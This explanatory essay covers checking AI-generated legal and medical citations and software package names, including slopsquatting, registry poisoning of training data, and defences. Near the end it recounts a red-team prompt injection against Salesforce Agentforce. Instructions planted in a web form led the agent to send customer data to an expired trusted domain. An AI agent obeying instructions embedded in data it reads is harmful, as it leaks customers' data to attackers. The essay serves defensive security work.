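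Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, an open-source checker the university released in October 2026. It extracts the case citations from a filing, checks that each case exists, and then assesses whether the case supports the text. It runs on IBM's Mellea framework, which lets developers write rules for a model's output as ordinary code and retries until the output meets them. Such a rule can require the model to answer "supported" or "not supported", but it can't check whether the answer is correct.

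The team tried the tool on 26 court filings with falsified citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. Georgia Tech calls the tool accurate but gives no error rate in its announcement. A law firm should therefore measure the tool's misses and false alarms on its own filings before relying on it.

### How a groundedness classifier judges support

A groundedness classifier is a model that judges whether a source text supports a statement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have offered such classifiers as cloud services, and a general-purpose model can do the same job if a developer prompts it to. A program splits an answer into statements and pairs each with a passage from the source. The classifier gives each pair a score, for example from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). The program then flags or blocks every statement that scores below the developer's threshold.

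Suppose the courier's note reads "Box dented at one corner, not opened", and a classifier returns these scores:

| Statement | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box had a dent. | 0.97 | passes | passes |
| The parcel arrived in poor condition. | 0.62 | passes | flagged |
| The kettle arrived cracked. | 0.31 | flagged | flagged |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier blocks the claim about the kettle, which the note doesn't support. At 0.7, it also blocks a fair paraphrase. A higher threshold catches more unsupported statements but also rejects more supported ones, so a developer has to choose it by testing on examples labelled by people.

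The classifier checks a statement only against a text, so it can't detect errors in the text itself. If the courier writes that the kettle was cracked when it wasn't, the classifier will approve the false statement. Magesh and colleagues point out that computer scientists call an answer grounded if it adheres to the documents provided, even if those documents are irrelevant or wrong, whereas a lawyer would call it grounded only if it rests on the law that governs the question. A faithful summary of an overruled case meets only the computer scientists' definition.

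Classifiers also reject good citations. *CiteGuard* (2025) tested models as judges of scientific citations and found that they accepted as few as 16–17% of the correct ones, because they lacked knowledge of the field and were misled by small differences in terminology. Its own method improves on this by retrieving more context for the claim and searching inside the papers.

Developers also need to decide what counts as a failure. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), GPT-4.1 compared 200 pairs of claims and cited abstracts from a system that answers questions about rare diseases, and classified 1.0% of the abstracts as explicitly contradicting the claim. This test is lenient because an abstract on an unrelated subject would pass it.

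### Medical papers that exist but don't support the claim

PubMed, the main index of medical literature, gives every paper a number called a PMID. Readers can open the record in seconds, so they can easily catch a false PMID, and they find a real one persuasive.

For *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had three open-weight models research unsolved biomedical questions with search tools, then checked 4,863 of their citations. About 35, or 0.7%, had an identifier that didn't exist. A language model read the title and abstract of each real source and found that 15.9% did not support the claim they were cited for. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the share at 10.6%. Even by the lower estimate, citations that didn't support their claim outnumbered invented ones by about 14 to 1, so checking only that sources exist would have caught very few of the bad citations.

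In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective but cited the PMID of an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines. The figure was roughly right and the text named the correct trial, so only the PMID was wrong. If the output had also included the title of the intended paper, an ordinary program could have found the mismatch by comparing that title with the PubMed record, without assessing the medical claim.

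The two estimates differ by a third, which gives some idea of how uncertain such judges are. On a sample of 118 citations, the judges agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.755 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But people without medical training agreed with the models much less, with kappas of 0.29 and 0.51, and flagged fewer citations. No medical experts have checked the verdicts yet. The true rate may well be nearer 10% than 16%, though a second reading of 149 citations against full texts gave 16.1%.

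A checker that reads only abstracts can miss evidence that appears only in a paper's tables. *Med-V1* (2026) describes small models that judge medical citations, and their use on 6,152 articles containing clinical guidelines. Two people reviewed 100 of the resulting cases and needed a separate category for those they couldn't settle from the title and abstract. The paper adds that a claim with the wrong source may still be true.

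Leading commercial models make similar mistakes, according to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), which summarises a preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues. Three models with web search wrote 270 reviews on cardiology. The share of faulty references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were invented references. In 77% of the errors, a valid PMID led to a different article, which comparing titles would usually reveal.

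Tools that search the literature can be very good at citing sources that exist. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, but only 5 of 33 from ChatGPT-4o, which mostly mentioned guidelines without details. Like LexisNexis's slogan, OpenEvidence's perfect score means that the links lead to real documents. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the details of 49.34% of ChatGPT-5's orthopaedic citations fully matched PubMed, but calls this an upper bound on reliability because the researchers didn't check whether the papers were relevant.

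*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a further test for a source that exists and supports the claim, which is whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. A small study of adults may support a sentence about a drug and still be a poor reason for giving the drug to a child. Likewise, the courier's note in the shop, "Box dented", might be enough to justify a $5 credit but not a $460 refund.

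### The arithmetic of false alarms

Take 1,000 references of which 40 are fake, and a checker that catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real references. It catches 38 fakes. It also flags 48 of the 960 real references, so it raises 86 flags, of which 38, or 44%, are right. In general, if $p$ is the share of fakes, $s$ the share of fakes caught and $f$ the share of real references wrongly flagged, then

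$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

The result depends heavily on $p$, which the checker doesn't control. The table applies the same checker to three sets of 1,000 references.

| Fakes in 1,000 | Fakes caught | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 237.5 | 37.5 | 86% |
| 40 | 38 | 48 | 44% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 49.8 | 7% |

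Benchmarks tend to resemble the top row because researchers plant enough errors to measure. About a quarter of the citations in Liu and colleagues' data are faulty. If Claude Code had the same error rates on a filing where only 4% of citations were faulty, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 76% to about 29%. This estimate is rough because the benchmark scores passages rather than whole citations.

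Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few fakes. The checker in the cardiology preprint caught 60 of 62 faulty references and wrongly flagged about 3 of 208 good ones, or 1.4%. If 40 of 1,000 references were fake, about 74% of its flags would be correct. But three errors are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and if that rate were 3%, only 57% of the flags would be correct.

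Whether 44% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged references. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, a person needs two to five minutes to find a medical reference by author and year and verify that it supports the claim. At that rate, checking 86 flagged references would take three to seven hours, while checking all 1,000 would take 33 to 83 hours. The checker would therefore be useful to an editor who reviews the flags, but a program that deleted every flagged reference would remove more real references than fake ones.

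The unflagged references also become more trustworthy. Only 2 of the remaining 914 are fake, or 0.2%, compared with 4% at the start. This improvement applies only to the kind of error that the checker tests for, so the 914 may still include many real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for.

Running a second checker on the flagged references helps less when its mistakes are related to those of the first, as they usually are. If both checkers search the same index, for example, both will wrongly flag a real case that is missing from it. If the second checker had the same error rates but its mistakes were unrelated, 36 fakes and only two or three real references would remain flagged, and 94% of the flags would be right.

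### When the record is incomplete

Liu and colleagues used a test set that included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fake and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better because it confirmed 40 of them through web searches and broader searches of CourtListener. It left another 33 undecided.

How much a failed lookup means can be calculated. Suppose the record contains a share $c$ of all real items and no fakes. Then

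$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

If 4% of citations are fake and the record covers 98% of real cases, a citation missing from the record has a 68% chance of being fake. If the record covers only 90%, the chance falls to 29%, so most of the missing citations are real. With a record as complete as the shop's order database, the chance is close to 100%.

Little-known cases are more likely to be missing from legal records, and newer models cite more of these cases. Some citations use numbers that only Westlaw, a subscription service, assigns. People who represent themselves are the most likely to be affected, since they rely on AI more and usually can't afford such a service. Canada has largely avoided this problem with CanLII, a free database that covers nearly all court judgments since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a cited case exists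 takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

Treating a failed search as a missing record can badly distort the results. When Jeong first checked his citations, some requests failed because he had sent too many, and his program treated these as missing records. This inflated the count of fabrications more than tenfold until he corrected the error.

### When the record is out of date

A complete record can also be out of date. An overruled decision stays in the database under the same citation, and a retracted paper keeps its identifier, so both still pass a lookup. CourtListener's collection doesn't record whether a case is still good law. A program that checks citations therefore also needs a source that tracks later events, such as a citator or a list of retractions, and that source can be out of date too.

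Restricting a model to a trusted database can leave it without the most recent information. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT had better sources than the legal tools in only one category, the questions that required such information. ChatGPT searched the web by default, while legal tools often search only their own collections.

For the shop, even a delay of minutes may be dangerous. Many companies run lookups on a copy of the database to avoid slowing down the original. If the shop updates its copy every night, a customer could receive her $64.00 in the morning and ask again in the afternoon, and the copy would still show order 482913 as not refunded. Even with the live database, two requests sent in the same second could both pass the check before the program recorded either refund. The program should therefore check for an earlier refund and record the new one in a single database transaction,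 so that the second request waits for the first to finish and then fails.

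## What happens when the attacker can write to the database

A database check fails if the attacker can write to the record. For instance, a dishonest outside seller could create order 482931 in the shop's database before an accomplice asks for the refund.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in software registries. PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) hold millions of packages of ready-made code, each of which a developer can install with a single command. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone finds out which names models tend to invent and registers one of them with malicious code. The install command, which would have failed before the registration, now succeeds and runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine. A plain lookup can't catch an invented name that an attacker has registered,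 because the name is now in the registry.

### What a match means in an open registry

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Finding a package name in either registry therefore proves only that somebody has registered it. A curated record limits who can add entries, so a match there also shows that a particular person or body accepted the entry.

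| Record | Who can add an entry | What a match proves |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI or npm | anyone | somebody registered the name |
| An organisation's own section of npm | that organisation | the organisation published the package |
| A company's list of approved packages | staff with permission | somebody at the company approved the package |
| The shop's order database | the shop's program and staff, and perhaps sellers | one of them entered the order |

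The defence in the second row protects some invented names. Models often recommend installing `@ember/service`, which exists only as part of a larger package. The Ember organisation owns every npm name that begins with `@ember/`, so no outsider can register it. PyPI also keeps a list of prohibited names.

The date a package was registered matters too. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends. The model can't have learned about such a package in training, so finding the name in the database later doesn't show that the model was right. A developer can apply the same test, though a model that searches the web may have good reason to recommend a new package.

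### How often models invent packages

In April 2026, Churilov repeated an experiment that Joseph Spracklen and others had run on models from 2023 and 2024. He gave the same roughly 40,000 programming questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Half came from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest.

In November 2026 he checked the names against the live registries, using two independent methods for each. He counted a name as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a package existed, he compared its creation date with the time the model had named it, so a package that someone registered afterwards still counted as hallucinated.

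| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 | 5 |
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented names, commercial models | 5.2% of package mentions on average | 3.6–5.0% |
| Invented names, open models | 21.7% on average | 4.8% (DeepSeek V3.2 only) |

The improvement is smaller than the table shows. Churilov tested only leading models, whereas the 2024 average for open models includes much weaker ones. He also removed several kinds of false alarm that the older method probably did not remove. Without those corrections, his five models would have scored between 4.6% and 6.1%, close to the 2024 average for commercial models.

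The rate also depends on the questions. In Churilov's study, models invented 2–3% of the packages they named in answer to Stack Overflow questions, and about 5% in answer to the machine-written ones. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found no invented packages in 1,134 programs that six models wrote for a benchmark of realistic tasks. Those tasks mostly called for well-known libraries, which models rarely get wrong. A developer who asks for something obscure runs a higher risk.

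An attacker benefits most from package names that many models invent. All five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the same names, so registering just one of them could reach users of four companies' models. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models given real users' prompts mostly made one-off mistakes and did not converge on the same names. This is compatible with Churilov's result, because the 104 shared names are under 5% of the distinct names in Churilov's data but account for about 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package.

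### When the check condemns correct code

Python developers may install a package under one name and import it into a program under another. To use the image-processing library OpenCV, for example, they install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`. A checker that looks up the imported name and finds no package called `cv2` will report a hallucination, although the code is correct.

This mistake affected Churilov's own results. Earlier versions of his paper reported 127 names that all five models invented, but 26 names on the underlying list came only from correct import statements. For the November version, he used a table that matches about 1,157 import names to their packages. This removed 906 supposed hallucinations, more than half of all those he withdrew. The table doesn't cover rarer mismatches, so the corrected rates may still be slightly too high.

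In a more extreme case, a checker without such a table would have raised 24 alarms on Hillah and colleagues' realistic tasks, 12 for `cv2` and 12 for `dateutil`, all of them false. Modules that come with the programming language cause similar errors because they don't need a registry entry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), counting these modules as invented would have raised the measured rates for Python by 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points.

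Exempting every known import name is unsafe because if a model tells someone to install `cv2`, the installer fetches whatever is registered under that exact name, which could be an attacker's package. Churilov therefore excused a name only if it appeared solely in import statements. A checker should likewise accept `import cv2` but reject an instruction to install `cv2`.

### How often attackers use this route

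About 1% of the package names that Churilov's models invented (25 of 2,282) had been registered within roughly six months. One of these packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty. The other 22 contained files that he did not inspect. Some of these 22 may belong to honest developers or to researchers who wanted to keep the names from attackers.

About 4.4% of the packages that the models mentioned were invented. If the registered names came up as often as the other invented names, a rough estimate from these figures is that one mention in 2,000 would lead to a package registered under an invented name. Only some of those packages would be malicious, and a developer would still have to install one.

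Churilov also found that at least 23 names suggested by the models had hosted malware in the past. For 13 of them, npm had already replaced the malware with a harmless placeholder. The other ten were on PyPI, which had removed the packages. The models may not have invented these names, since the packages had once existed, but the suggestions would have been dangerous while the malware was online.

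An accident provided some evidence on whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. The day after Churilov privately sent his list of shared names to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, he published it by mistake, and it stayed public for six months. In that time, 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others were registered, about 1% of each group. But the test could have detected only a large effect, and the archived copy was downloaded just 20 times, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a list circulated widely among criminals.

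Attackers can therefore use slopsquatting, but they have seldom done so so far. That could change quickly, because registration is free and Churilov's experiment cost only about $1,160 in model fees. The danger is also greater if a coding agent installs packages without asking anyone. For now, a plain lookup is still worth running because it would have stopped about 99% of the invented names in his study, but the names that can do harm are among the 1% it would have missed.

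### Checks that go beyond existence

Developers can add several other checks, each with its own gap.

| Defence | What it tests | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Package age and history | whether the package is new or has few releases | an attacker who waits and publishes updates |
| Maintainer details | whether the package names its author and links to source code | false details |
| Malware database | whether someone has reported the package | new malware |
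| Lockfile | whether the package is the one the project installed before | a bad package at its first installation |
| Approved list | whether the company has accepted the package | a mistaken approval |

**Age and history.** Hillah and colleagues give each warning a probability and do not simply block or allow a package. A name missing from the registry gets 0.98. A package that is less than 180 days old and names no author starts at 0.30, a figure based on the researchers' judgement. If people then review such packages and find $s$ bad ones and $f$ harmless ones, the probability becomes

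$$\frac{3+s}{10+s+f}$$

After 20 harmless packages and no bad ones, it would fall to 0.10. A company could have a person review any package above 0.20 and block only those above 0.90, so an unfamiliar new package would cause a short delay rather than a failed build.

In tests on 1,734 programs, this method raised ten warnings that a plain lookup missed. All ten were for two packages that the researchers' prompts had requested by name, so the models had not invented them. Hillah and colleagues don't claim that either package is malicious. The result shows that the rule can flag a registered package, but not that it catches attacks. Both packages had more than one release, and the rule flagged them because they were recent and had an empty author field, which an attacker could easily fill in.

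Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, combined a lookup with a classifier trained on ten features of a package's name and registry entry. They tested the system on code that two small Llama models wrote in response to 300 prompts, many of them designed to make the models invent package names. It flagged 179 names, half of which already existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu take this as evidence that a lookup alone misses half of the problem.

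That conclusion is too strong. Raj and Sahu did not confirm that any of the registered packages were malicious, and 54 of the 90 flags were for names under which developers import well-known projects. The name `pil` alone accounts for 36. Developers write `import PIL` to use the image library Pillow, so much of the flagged code may have been correct. The system had a table of import names but used it only when a name was not registered on PyPI. Raj and Sahu chose this order so that an attacker could not evade the classifier by registering an import name, but it also causes false alarms.

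A rule that flags a package only if it lists neither a maintainer nor a link to the code-sharing site GitHub did as well as the classifier. The rule's average F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) was 0.99, and the classifier's was 0.98. These scores are based on 2 to 12 hallucinated packages per model. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that an attacker could add convincing details, which they didn't test, and that the classifier would wrongly flag new legitimate packages for months.

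**Malware databases.** OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists known malicious packages. It had entries for all 23 package names with a malware history in Churilov's study, so a program that checked it would have caught them. It can't protect people who install a malicious package before anyone has reported it.

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a fingerprint of its files, so that later installations fetch the same code. This protects a project if someone tampers with a package it already uses. But if a developer accepts an attacker's package once, later installations from the lockfile will fetch that package too.

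**Approved lists.** A company can restrict installations to packages that its staff have approved. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) enforces such a list while the model is writing. It watches for an install command, then masks every token that would lead away from a listed name, as a structured-output engine masks tokens that would break a schema. The model writes freely everywhere else. When the list held every package on PyPI, five models produced no invented package names and did as well as before on a standard coding test. The average response took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer.

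The result of zero depends on the list of allowed names. If a developer copies the whole registry after an attacker has registered an invented name, the mask allows that name. A mask can also replace an invented name with the name of the wrong existing package, just as an enum of real orders can hide a mistake in an order number. This matters because 54 of Churilov's 104 shared names differed by one character from the name of a registered package, which might be the intended one or an attacker's imitation. PackMonitor's tests covered only install commands in chat answers, so a developer would need other controls for packages listed in project files.

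An approved list is the best of these defences for an agent that installs software by itself, because the attacker can't add to it. Someone has to approve each new package, though. Age, maintainer details and malware records help that person decide which requests need a closer look. Giving the model relevant package information in its prompt can reduce the number of bad requests. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, this lowered the average rate of invented Python packages across eight models from 24.7% to 11.5%.

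### When a registry trains the model

Developers can also use a registry to train a model not to invent package names. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) have a model write code, look up each package it names, and train it on the results. The training makes existing names more likely and nonexistent ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. They then vary the prompts that led the model to invent names and repeat the process. This reduced invented packages by 88% in one DeepSeek coding model and by 78% in a larger one.

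The method depends on the registry to label each name as real or invented. If an attacker registers an invented name before training, its label changes to real, and training makes the model recommend the attacker's package more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning. They point out that the process would not reveal it, because a malicious registration looks the same as an honest one.

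Poisoned training would be harder to undo than a wrong lookup. Once a registry deletes a malicious package, the next lookup fails and the program is safe again. But the model would still tend to generate the package's name until someone retrained it, and another attacker might register the name in the meantime if the registry allowed it.

Spracklen and colleagues recommend training on a saved copy of the registry, audited for malicious registrations. The problem would probably be small at present, since Churilov found that only about 1% of invented names were registered within six months. An auditor could start with packages newer than the model's training data, although this would miss the oldest malicious ones.

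### A trusted domain for five dollars

Web addresses have the same weakness as package names, because their owners can change. In some programming languages, such as Go, developers refer to packages by web address. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that small models invented more than half of the GitHub addresses they gave for Go packages.

Agentforce, a product from the software company Salesforce, lets companies build AI agents that work with their customer records. Salesforce kept a list of trusted domains that these agents' output could contact. One domain had expired and become available for purchase while still on the list, according to a report by the security company Noma that Salesforce Ben quotes. Noma's researchers registered it for about five dollars, O'Reilly recounts.

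They combined this with a prompt injection. Many companies have a web form for enquiries from potential customers, and Salesforce stores the answers with the other customer records. The researchers put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions and sent customer data to the researchers' domain in a request for an image, according to The Hacker News (2025). The security controls did not block the request because it went to an approved address.

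The attack worked because an outsider could change both the customer database, through the form, and the ownership of a domain on the trusted list. Noma reported the flaw in July 2025. Salesforce then regained control of the domain and began to block agents from sending output to addresses that aren't on its trusted list. Blocking alone would not have stopped the attack, because the expired domain was on the list. A company that relies on approved domains also has to track who owns them and when they expire, and remove those it no longer uses.

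### False entries in indexes and document stores

Bibliographic indexes can pick up false entries without any attacker. Google Scholar, for example, may add an entry for an invented work when a published paper cites it. The audit of 111 million references screened out entries with few citations, but a false entry could pass this screen if several authors used models that invented the same reference.

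Someone could also create a false entry deliberately by uploading a paper under a title that models tend to invent. If the title and authors matched the invented reference, a checker that compared both would accept it. An editor would have to check where the paper appeared and whether it supports the claim. Spracklen and colleagues say their training method could also rely on bibliographic databases, so false entries could poison that training too.

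Document stores that supply text for a model's prompt carry a similar risk. If an outsider adds a document containing false statements, a groundedness classifier will approve an answer that repeats them. The operator can reduce the risk by recording who supplied each document and not treating an outsider's document as confirmation of that outsider's claim. Trust labels like those in FIDES could enforce this if the system labels each document by its author and doesn't trust it just for being in the company's own database.

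The shop can protect its refunds in the same way, by checking a second record that the seller can't change. Before paying a refund, the program can check with the payment provider that the shop received $64.00 for order 482931 and hasn't already returned it. A false order has no matching payment, so this check stops the refund. If the accomplice did pay, the refund goes back to the card she used, and she and the seller gain nothing unless the shop has also paid him. The shop can prevent that gain by holding back the seller's share until the refund period ends, or by deducting each refund from what it owes him.
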